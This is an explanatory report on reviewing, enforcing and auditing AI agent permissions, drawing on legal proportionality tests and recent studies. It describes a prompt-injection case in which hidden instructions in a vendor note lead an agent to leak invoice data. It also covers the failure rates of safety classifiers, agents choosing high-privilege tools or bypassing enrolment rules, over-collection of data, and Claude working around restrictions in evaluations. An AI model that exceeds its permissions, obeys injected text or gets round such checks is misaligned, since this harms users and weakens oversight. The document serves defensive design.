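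Parisel's worked example includes a finance agent and a software release agent. The finance agent can write to the wire transfer system and to a queue of signing approvals. The release agent reads that queue and the release manifest, which lists the contents of a new software version. An entry in the queue can authorise access to the manifest. The company allows a distance of up to 0.5 within one agent's effective autonomy and links agents at 0.21875 or more.

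| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finance agent's own permissions | 1.75 × 1/32 ≈ 0.055 | Within the limit of 0.5 |
| Release agent's own permissions | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 | Within the limit of 0.5 |
| Finance agent's permissions combined with the release agent's | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 | Within the limit of 0.5 |
| Finance agent's influence on the release agent | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 | Reaches the threshold, so the agents are linked |

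Both agents pass the reviewer's check on how far apart their permissions are. The method still flags the pair because the finance agent can authorise access for an agent it can influence. A reviewer who saw the two requests separately would probably have approved both.

The warning depends heavily on the threshold. If the company had set it at 0.25, there would be no link and no warning. The reading and paying agents would also go undetected if they used only the accounts team's resources, because the greatest possible distance within a team is 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016. The company could lower the threshold to 0.01 and record that an entry on the list authorises a payment, but it would then have many more links between agents to review.

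Parisel presents the method as a way to identify arrangements that need review, not as proof that harm will occur. The method doesn't account for the order of events, and the distance is the same whether an agent reads a file or deletes it. The example is invented. A company with few agents could instead apply the Rule of Two to connected agents as if they were one, which would catch the invoice payments without any calculation.

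### Fixed ceilings or a decision each time

A careful reviewer could reach many of these results by balancing each request. Ceilings are still useful because reviewers make mistakes and work under time pressure, and a requester or an agent may mislead them. Persuading a reviewer to lift a limit achieves nothing if the reviewer has no power to lift it.

Ceilings also block some worthwhile tasks. Suppose a company receives 200 requests a year for agents that would have all three properties without supervision, and two of these would each cause a leak costing €500,000. A reviewer approves all the harmless requests and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, so the expected loss is 2 × 10% × €500,000 = €100,000 a year. A ceiling would prevent that loss but block the 198 harmless tasks. If each task is worth €300, blocking them costs €59,400 a year, so the ceiling is better. If each is worth €1,000,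 blocking them costs €198,000, so case-by-case review is better.

These figures are invented, and they leave out harm that money can't compensate for. They still indicate that ceilings make most sense when the possible harm is severe, reviewers often miss it, and the blocked tasks are worth little or can be done another way.

When a ceiling rules out a useful task, redesigning the task can recover some of the benefit. A flood relief charity might want an agent to read emails at night, check people's records and book emergency rooms. Nobody would be awake to approve the bookings, so the Rule of Two forbids this design, although balancing might well favour it. The charity could replace the emails with a form that offers fixed choices. The agent would then read no free text from strangers and could make the bookings on its own.

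The organisation can revise a ceiling through a general change of policy, after considering all the tasks it affects, but the person reviewing one urgent request should not be able to. Penalties that increase near a ceiling can discourage an agent from approaching it, but they don't replace the ceiling.

### Absolute rights and the essence of a right

Courts also refuse to balance some rights. In 2002, German police who believed Magnus Gäfgen had kidnapped an 11-year-old boy threatened to hurt him, hoping to find the child alive. The boy was already dead. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment, which even the aim of saving a life could not justify. A court that balanced the interests might have excused the threat, but under the absolute rule police cannot justify ill-treatment by claiming an emergency.

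Most rights can be limited, but the EU Charter requires any limit to respect the core, or "essence", of the right and to be proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom. The court found that the law was disproportionate, but that it left the essence of the right to private life intact because it did not reveal the content of messages. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that giving public authorities general access to the content of communications would compromise the essence of that right.

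A company could use a similar distinction. It could forbid any agent from having general access to the content of employees' messages, and apply the balancing test to requests for narrower access or for details such as the sender and date. The comparison is imperfect, because *Schrems* concerned public authorities and an employer has different powers. But with this limit, the company would reject the agent that predicts resignations without having to grade its benefit.

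The word "essence" is too vague to serve as a ceiling for software. Even a more precise rule contains terms that someone must interpret. Judges must decide what counts as inhuman treatment, and a company must decide what counts as sensitive data under the Rule of Two. If a manager could relabel the personnel folder as ordinary data, the ceiling would offer little protection, so someone other than the requester should control the labels.

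Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes combining ceilings with balancing. An organisation would first exclude AI uses that violate minimum rights, however well they perform, then compare the remaining options on several criteria. Ahn would also bar agents from consequential actions outside boundaries that people have authorised in advance. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no working system or test results.

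The reviewer should check for forbidden purposes first, to avoid spending days narrowing a permission that the company will never grant. The check for forbidden combinations should come at the end, because limits such as the Rule of Two can't be applied until the reviewer knows whether a person will approve the agent's actions.

### Training models to respect limits

Developers can also try to train models to respect limits. Microsoft has described its superintelligence work as "humanist". According to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, announced a team to build systems that are controllable and subordinate to people.

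A developer could pursue that aim by training a model to prioritize human control over finishing its task. Such a model would leave a task unfinished rather than work around a limit.

Suppose one supplier has moved its invoices to a website that the invoice agent has no permission to open. If the agent's developer had trained it this way, it would give the manager an incomplete summary and explain what is missing, even if it could get the invoices another way. The manager could then request access to the website, and the company could review the request.

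In Bostrom's terms, such training tries to shape a model's goals instead of limiting what it can do. Good training may keep a model within a limit that the company forgot to build into its software, but a limit in the software still holds if the training fails. The company should therefore keep the payment system closed to the agent until the manager approves a payment, even if the agent's developer has trained it to wait.

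## Choosing who decides the request

Making the manager approve each payment protects the company only if the manager reads the requests. Someone also has to decide whether the agent gets access to the payment system at all. A company can give either decision to the user, the agent, separate software, or a person or body with no stake in the task.

| Reviewer | Speed | Independence | Knowledge | Likely error |
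|---|---|---|---|---|
| User at a prompt | Seconds, but it interrupts their work | Low, because the user wants the task done | Knows the aim, but often not the agent's earlier steps | Approving without reading |
| The agent | Immediate | None | Knows the task and its own steps | Taking more access than the task needs |
| Fixed rule | Immediate | High, if the requester didn't write it | Only what its author foresaw | Mishandling an unforeseen case |
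| Second model | Seconds | Partial, because it may share the agent's mistakes | Only the text it receives | Treating a vague instruction as consent |
| Independent body | Hours or days | High | Knows the test, but relies on the applicant for facts | Accepting a one-sided account |

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Researchers often cite this figure to show that people approve requests too readily, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* does. Anthropic links it to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them.

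The 93% approval rate alone can't show that users were careless. If 93% of the prompts were for harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would have approved the same share. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the commands were dangerous.

A better test shows people a request they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which gives a newer approval rate of 97%, describes such an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is stronger evidence of fatigue than the 93% approval rate, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were hastier from the start.

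The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making an automated check the default. That check, a model that classifies each action as safe or dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

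Users are much more willing to reject a plan. Anthropic reports that they turn down 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may read plans more carefully, or they may want the work done differently, so this doesn't prove they would spot a dangerous plan. But it suggests that a company could get more thought from the manager by asking for one decision about how the agent will handle the invoices than by asking for 40 about its steps.

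### What the user sees at the prompt

Even an attentive user may approve a bad request if the prompt leaves out important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

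Sometimes the fact needed to judge a request lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

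Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one version and decided 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
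| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the shortest one. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, so such prompts are practical for only a small share of an agent's actions.

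Users could instead decide in advance by writing their own rules. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved or rejected each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excess actions, while those who set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked 39.6%.

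The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked, participants usually approved. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

In a third group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It correctly referred all seven excess actions, but participants approved 46.1% of them, so accurate screening achieves little if the person making the final decision approves requests too easily.

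Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% of the people who reviewed every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Approving a request to read private messages is harder to defend, because it also exposes the people who wrote them.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what a user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. They also recommend letting users reject an agent's whole approach, because an agent refused permission to email a file might otherwise ask to upload it.

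### Whether agents limit their own access

The agent knows its next step best, but if a company lets it choose its own tools, it may choose one more powerful than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that six often did this. Each of the 544 simulated tasks came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The low-privilege tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time an agent called them. The researchers counted a failure if the agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns while a suitable low-privilege one remained untried.

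In one scenario, a user wants to enrol a student in a biology course, but the ordinary enrolment tool is briefly unavailable. One small model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although it could have retried the first tool or used two other ordinary ones.

Failure rates ranged from under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Errors made failures more common, so these rates reflect how agents handle errors as well as which tools they choose first. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

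General safety training did not reliably help. Training one small model to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but raised its rate of unnecessary high-privilege use from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer low privileges and retry before escalating reduced the rate, though less once tools began to fail. Training specifically against unnecessary high-privilege use worked better. It cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% of tasks, which is still high, with little loss of general ability. Newer models may do better, and real tools are seldom as interchangeable as those in the test.

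Agents also collect information that nobody asked for. For example, a user asks a banking agent for an account balance, and the agent also retrieves the transaction history and card details. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare. Annotators identified the smallest set of tools that each request literally required. The researchers compared precise, moderate and vague wordings that needed the same tools.

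All seven models tested called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 to 2.39 times as many on average. They called almost exactly the tools needed when the request was precise, but 2.7 times as many when it was vague. People judged 340 of the extra calls and considered 71.2% unwanted, 11.8% wanted and the rest neutral.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing two possible mistakes. Let c⁻ be the cost of leaving out a needed tool and c⁺ the cost of calling an unnecessary one. An agent minimising the expected cost should call a tool if the probability that the task needs it is above this threshold:

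τ = c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

If leaving out a needed tool is four times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the threshold τ is 1/5, so the agent calls any tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, not a description of what happens inside a model. On this interpretation, a company has a reason to set the threshold itself, because much of the harm from an unnecessary call falls on other people.

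Asking an agent for reasons can increase the number of tools it calls. On the moderate and vague requests, four models called 2.28 times as many tools as necessary. When they had to justify each call, the figure rose to 2.42. When they had to remove calls that the request didn't support, it fell to 1.74. With both requirements, it fell to 1.68, although the agents then called 89% of the tools they needed, down from 94%. A permission form that only asks an agent to explain its request could therefore increase access, so the form also needs a step where someone or something takes access away.

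### How well rules and second models decide

A fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the request is, so it suits setting maximum permissions and granting routine access. But it can't account for situations its author didn't foresee, so some companies use a second model to decide the harder cases.

Claude Code's automatic mode combines the two. A fixed list lets the agent read and search files. The agent can also edit files within its project without a check, because the developer can review those changes later. A classifier model decides whether to allow most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so neither those explanations nor instructions hidden in that material can influence it directly. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks a person.

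Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

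*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites outside tests in which the classifier missed up to 81% of the actions it should have stopped and 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope. The miss rate depends on the test, and was 11% for the obviously dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

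Deciding whether a user authorised an action is easier than weighing the action against other people's rights. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to work through the same steps as the Dutch court in the SyRI case, from interference to necessity in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the European Court's in 22 cases.

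With step-by-step instructions from an expert, the model covered almost every step and scored 4.45 out of 5 for thoroughness. But it predicted the result correctly in only 77% of cases, the same as if it had always found a violation. The students found it weakest on the last step, which includes proportionality. In a Turkish prison case, the model missed the court's practical reason for accepting limits on photocopies sent to a prisoner, which was that checking large numbers of them would overburden the staff. A company should therefore not treat a well-organised answer as evidence that the model has balanced the interests well.

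Other tests give mixed results. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found in five experiments that some models responded to a rule's wording and purpose much as people did when deciding whether someone had broken it. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grading of a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from the human examiners'. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a model's ranking of the systems agreed with that of human experts, but the model judged 8.8% of legal answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the experts judged 41.8% useful. A permission reviewer that strict would refuse a lot of legitimate work.

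People trained in the test don't always agree either, as the split among the judges in *Bank Mellat* shows. In Raina and colleagues' study, the students' thoroughness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This second figure is low because nearly all the scores were high, which made agreement by chance likely. The students were rating the model's reasoning, not deciding cases, so both figures are only indirect evidence of how consistently lawyers apply the test.

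Three models that did the same rating agreed with each other more, scoring 0.41, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) similarly found that models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable varied much less than people's. A company might value that consistency for routine requests, but for close ones it could give the false impression that reasonable people would all agree.

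### When the agent and its judge make the same mistake

A second model that judges an agent's requests protects people less if it tends to approve the unnecessary ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the unnecessary tools that different models called and found an average overlap of 0.76. If one model called three unnecessary tools and another called the same three plus one more, their overlap would be 0.75. The overlap was also high between models from different developers, so using a judge from another company may not help much.

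Suppose an agent asks for too much access in 20 of 100 tasks. If the judge catches 90% of bad requests and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it approves two of the 20. If the judge shares the agent's mistake in half of the 20 cases, it approves those ten and one of the other ten, for a total of 11. The judge would still catch 90% in a test that used bad requests unrelated to the agent's mistakes.

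In the Colombian study, the judge was harsher on a model from its own family than on most of the other models, which is some evidence against favouritism. But a judge can mark a related model harshly and still miss the same problems that model misses. To find those problems, the company should test the judge on excessive requests that the company's own agents have made. It can also have the judge compare each request with a narrower permission, instead of only deciding whether the request sounds reasonable.

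### What surveillance approval offers

Governments already use independent reviewers for some of their most intrusive powers. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister usually decides whether to issue an interception warrant. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and must give written reasons for a refusal. In an urgent case, surveillance can begin before approval, but a commissioner must review it within three working days.

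American wiretap law requires investigators to explain in their application why a wiretap is necessary. They must state that normal methods have failed, or explain why those methods appear unlikely to work or too dangerous. They don't have to try every other method first. An order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it.

A company could ask for the same explanation in a permission request. "The supplier list missed 12 of 40 invoices last month" would be a better reason for wider access than "The list might miss something", which would not be a good reason because the manager could easily try the list.

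Judges rarely refuse surveillance applications in either country. This could mean that judges approve applications without much scrutiny, or that officials expect a careful review and drop or fix weak applications beforehand. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose two reviewers each refuse one application in 100. The first also protects people by asking questions that lead applicants to withdraw or narrow another 20, while the second approves the other 99 as submitted.

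A company can learn more about its reviewers by counting the requests they narrow and by occasionally submitting a bad one, such as a request for payroll access for an agent that only summarises invoices. The bad request uses the same idea as the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, and it would test the reviewer without exposing real data.

Surveillance hearings are also one-sided, because telling the target would defeat the purpose. Since 2015, the US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy in some cases. A company seldom needs such secrecy, so it can ask an employee representative to comment before an agent gets access to staff messages. It can also choose a reviewer who doesn't work for the manager making the request.

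### Sending small requests to rules and large ones to people

An independent person can't review every action an agent takes, and a user who tries to will probably stop reading. A company could instead send each request to the first reviewer on this list whose condition it meets:

1. If the request breaks a ceiling, software refuses it.
2. If it would expose other people's private data, have an effect on them that nobody can undo, or serve a new purpose, an independent person decides, unless such a person has already approved that kind of access for the task.
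3. If it falls within limits already approved for the task and the company can easily undo the result, a fixed rule grants it.
4. Otherwise the user decides, after seeing the original instruction and the combined effect of the agent's steps.

A second model can check requests that a rule or the user would decide. It should be able to refuse a request or send it to a person, but not to grant access beyond the approved limits. Its mistakes would then cause delays or leave the existing protection unchanged.

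| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read this month's messages from suppliers on an approved list | Fixed rule |
| Pay a €4,200 invoice from a known supplier | The manager |
| Read the personnel folder to look for missing invoices | Independent person |
| Read outside email and make payments without approval | Software refuses |

The manager decides whether to approve the payment because the company bears the loss if it is wrong. If the agent were paying wages, a mistake could leave an employee unable to pay the rent, so an independent person should approve the arrangement before the manager starts approving individual payments.

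Suppose the company receives 1,000 requests a month. Software settles 950, users decide 45, and an independent person decides five. At 33 seconds per request, users would spend about 25 minutes on their 45, and the independent person could spend an hour on each of the five. These figures are invented, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement. If users still approved planted bad requests, the company could apply a stricter rule to that kind of request or send it to the independent person.

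As with ceilings, the requester and the agent shouldn't control the labels that determine the route. The software should also count related requests together. Otherwise an agent could read the whole folder by requesting one employee's file at a time, with each request small enough for a rule to approve.

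## Enforcing, recording and revisiting the decision

Suppose the company decides that the invoice agent may read messages from listed suppliers but not the personnel folder. The easiest way to apply the decision is to add a line to the agent's instructions: "Do not open the personnel folder." The agent would still have access to the folder, so the restriction depends on the model following the instruction.

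Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, point out that an agent enforcing its own limits relies on the same fallible reasoning it uses to interpret untrusted text, so a successful prompt injection can also weaken those limits. A model may also ignore a limit without any attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of treating it as a reason to stop.

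Instructions do have some effect. When Millstone and colleagues gave agents six rules for handling data, the share of runs in which the final answer contained an exact protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules. The agents revealed protected data less often in their answers but read it almost as often, so the rules would do little for an employee who objects to an agent reading her message about sick leave.

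### Three ways to enforce a limit outside the model

The simplest way to enforce a limit is never to issue the credential. If the agent's software has no credential that the payment system accepts, no email can get it to make a payment there. This suits outright refusals and ceilings, but it is too coarse for an agent that needs part of a service.

A narrow token gives the agent access to only part of a service. The mail server could issue one that allows reading but not sending and expires at the end of the month. But a token can't limit the agent to listed suppliers if the mail server offers no such permission.

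Separate software between the agent and the service can fill that gap by examining each call and applying limits that the service doesn't offer. It can check only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also has a command line and the mailbox password, it can bypass the software and reach the inbox directly, so only the checking software should have the password.

### How one boundary check works

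Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda, a data company, and based their design on its production system. They call it out-of-band policy enforcement, because the rules and the agent's identity travel by a route that the agent can't change. ToolFence decides whether a call may go ahead, whereas this design also edits what comes back. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks for a list of messages. The platform running it attaches the agent's identity to the call, so the agent can't pose as one with wider access.
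2. A component called a connector translates the call into the terms the rules use: who is asking, for what operation, on which records and fields.
3. The software applies two sets of rules. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and a second set for this particular agent can only narrow that. The software then permits the call, refuses it or holds it for a decision outside the agent. If no owner rule allows the call, the software refuses it.
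4. If it permits the call, it can narrow the request, for example by adding "from listed suppliers" to the search.
5. It sends the request with a credential that the agent never sees.
6. When the messages arrive, it removes any records and fields the agent may not have, masks secrets such as passwords in the remaining text, and gives the agent the rest.
7. It logs the decision.

A record has to satisfy both sets of rules before the agent can see it. The other limits combine in a similar way:

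maximum number of records = min(n_owner, n_agent)

visible fields = F_owner ∩ F_agent

Suppose the owner's rules allow access to 500 messages at a time, showing the sender, amount, due date and attachment. The agent's rules allow 100 at a time, showing the sender, amount, due date and full text. The agent then gets at most 100 messages at a time, with only the sender, amount and due date, because its own rules leave out the attachment and the owner's rules leave out the full text.

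Millstone and colleagues prove that whoever builds the agent can't restore access that the owner withheld, provided that certain conditions hold, including that every call passes through the check and that the connector describes the data correctly. They don't claim that the software can tell whether the owner chose the right limit, which is a question for the proportionality review.

Connectors can take a lot of work. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, which found that only 234 came with a description of their output's structure. For the rest, somebody would have to write one and keep it up to date for the software to remove fields reliably.

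### What the tests found

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with 71 tasks in simulated versions of two office systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, all older than the current leading models. They counted a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. For the last two rows of the table, another model judged the work.

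| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and boundary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request fulfilled, allowed or not | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work finished safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

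Many tasks were variants of the same scenario. When the researchers gave every scenario equal weight, the boundary check reduced failures by 41 percentage points instead of 57, which is still a large effect.

Part of the fall in fulfilled requests was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the rules refused or held for a decision, and none of those counted as fulfilled. But the agents fulfilled only 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the software narrowed the exchange. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the tests give little evidence of how often such a check would obstruct ordinary office work.

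Checking later worked much less well. When a second model reviewed Claude Sonnet's messages before they reached the user, the failure rate was 58.6%, because by then the agent had already read the data or made the change.

Controls on whole records were not enough either, preventing failure in only 46.7% of runs in the tests with Claude Sonnet. The rest of the protection came from removing fields, blocking some changes and masking text inside permitted records. The same problem would arise in the shared inbox, where a supplier's message about an invoice might also mention that somebody in accounts is ill.

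The check did not stop agents from drawing inferences. In four of 1,065 runs, an agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. An agent that sees only a filtered part of the inbox may also mistake it for the whole and give the manager a list with three invoices missing. A warning would help, but it could reveal that protected messages exist.

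### The written record

The software can apply a limit without any trace of why the company chose it. The reasons need a separate record, which might look like this for the invoice agent:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | List the supplier, amount and due date for each invoice received this month |
| Permission | Read-only access to messages from listed suppliers |
| Alternatives considered | The whole inbox with the personnel folder closed; a separate billing address |
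| Reasons | The closed folder gave two more usable summaries per hundred attempts but exposed unrelated senders; suppliers do not yet use the billing address |
| Conditions | No sending, and no stored memory after the summary |
| Expiry | The last working day of the month |
| Person answerable | The accounts manager for the task, and the head of security for the limits |

The last entry should name a person rather than "the finance team", so that a specific individual is responsible for answering complaints. In an interview with Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio suggests that the business leader who approved the use should answer for the outcome, and the security chief for what the agent can reach and how quickly somebody can stop it. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 15% of organisations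 said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

The AEPD recommends keeping a record of responsibilities, decisions and actions that nobody can alter unnoticed. Minor permissions need less documentation. If a fixed rule grants routine requests, the company can record its reasons for the rule once instead of for every request.

Public bodies often have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions. The EU Charter, for example, places this duty on the EU's own administration. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker has to justify the outcome in the reasons given. It isn't enough for the outcome to be justifiable.

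A company could hold itself to the same standard. Suppose it lets the agent read the whole inbox and records only "needed for invoices" as its reason. An employee complains, and the company then discovers that the supplier list would have missed 12 invoices. The company could use that finding to support a new decision, but not to justify the first one, because it didn't have the finding at the time.

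Companies differ from public bodies in who reads the reasons for a decision. A public body normally gives its reasons to the person affected, who can use them to decide whether to appeal. A company's permission record usually stays in a file that only insiders see. The company could publish a short version for employees, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### What an auditor could check

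An auditor would compare the written decisions with the agent's log and its live permissions. Useful questions include:

- Does every active permission have a decision behind it that has not expired?
- Does the credential allow more than the decision does?
- Did any call reach a service without passing through the check?
- Are there trial results for the alternatives that the reviewer rejected?
- Did the requester change any label that affected the result?

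The AEPD also suggests keeping the agent's inputs, settings and intermediate data so that somebody can repeat a decision. Even with these records, the auditor can only check whether the reviewer gave a reason for calling an intrusion "light" and whether the facts in it were true, not whether the judgment was right.

The log is itself a privacy risk. If it copies every message the agent opens, those messages are stored in a second place. Millstone and colleagues recommend logging as little as possible, deleting the log soon and not using it in decisions about workers' employment. An entry could record the message number, the time and the permission used, but not the text.

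Many organisations could not pass such an audit today. In an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, 49% said they could fully see and audit every action an agent takes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). A larger share, 84%, said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems (Zorz).

Two other surveys give lower figures. In Salt Security's survey, which drew more than 380 responses, 12.5% said they could consistently track every stage of an agent's work, from the first instruction to the result. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* notes that the sample is not representative. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports on a survey commissioned by Strata, an identity software company, in which 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person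 or system across all their environments and 21% kept a real-time register of their agents.

The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. All of them rely on respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and all three sponsors sell security or identity products, so they benefit from alarming results. Still, even the most favourable figure for full auditing is below half.

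### When to review the decision again

A permission can be proportionate in January and excessive in June although nobody has touched it. Different changes reopen different parts of the review.

| What changed | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| The expiry date arrived | Whether anyone still needs the task |
| The manager wants the agent to chase late invoices too | The purpose, and everything that follows from it |
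| The agent gained a tool | Necessity, and forbidden combinations |
| The developer replaced the model | Success rates, and how much supervision the agent needs |
| The mail service began to offer narrower permissions | Necessity |
| The agent caused an incident | The estimates of harm used in balancing |
| The agent keeps asking for more access | Whether the permission is too narrow or someone is attacking the agent |

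Expiry dates matter because without them nobody has a reason to revisit the decision. Nandakumara says organisations plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". When access expires, whoever wants it has to ask again.

A new model makes the old trial results unreliable. It might be able to find the invoices from senders and subject lines alone, in which case the company can narrow the permission. It might also find harmful uses for tools that the old model handled badly. Often the company can rerun the original trial instead of repeating the whole review. The AEPD wants organisations to control when updates go live and to be able to return to an earlier version.

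After an incident, the company should suspend the access, then review it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped giving Claude live web access in its internal evaluations after the events in its October report. The company should also check any other agents with the same permission. Suspending access quickly is a problem, since only 17.5% of respondents to Salt Security's survey said they could automatically interrupt an agent that behaved unexpectedly.

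Repeated requests can be a warning even when each one is harmless. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of approvals rises, because of approval fatigue. If the manager approves the same harmless lookup 40 times a month, a fixed rule could allow that lookup without widening the agent's access any further.

### How permissions accumulate

Suppose a company approves ten permissions a month for its agents and withdraws four. After two years, 144 remain. Each may have had a good reason when it was approved, but many will be for tasks that are now finished.

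The number of possible permission combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent with four permissions has six possible pairs, while one with 12 has 66. Suppose one reviewer lets an agent read outside email in March, another lets it open customer records in June, and a third lets it send reports without approval in September. The agent now has all three properties in the Rule of Two, although nobody approved that combination. Each review should therefore consider everything the agent can already do, as well as what it is asking for. Leases and budgets also help, because they remove old access without anyone having to remember it.

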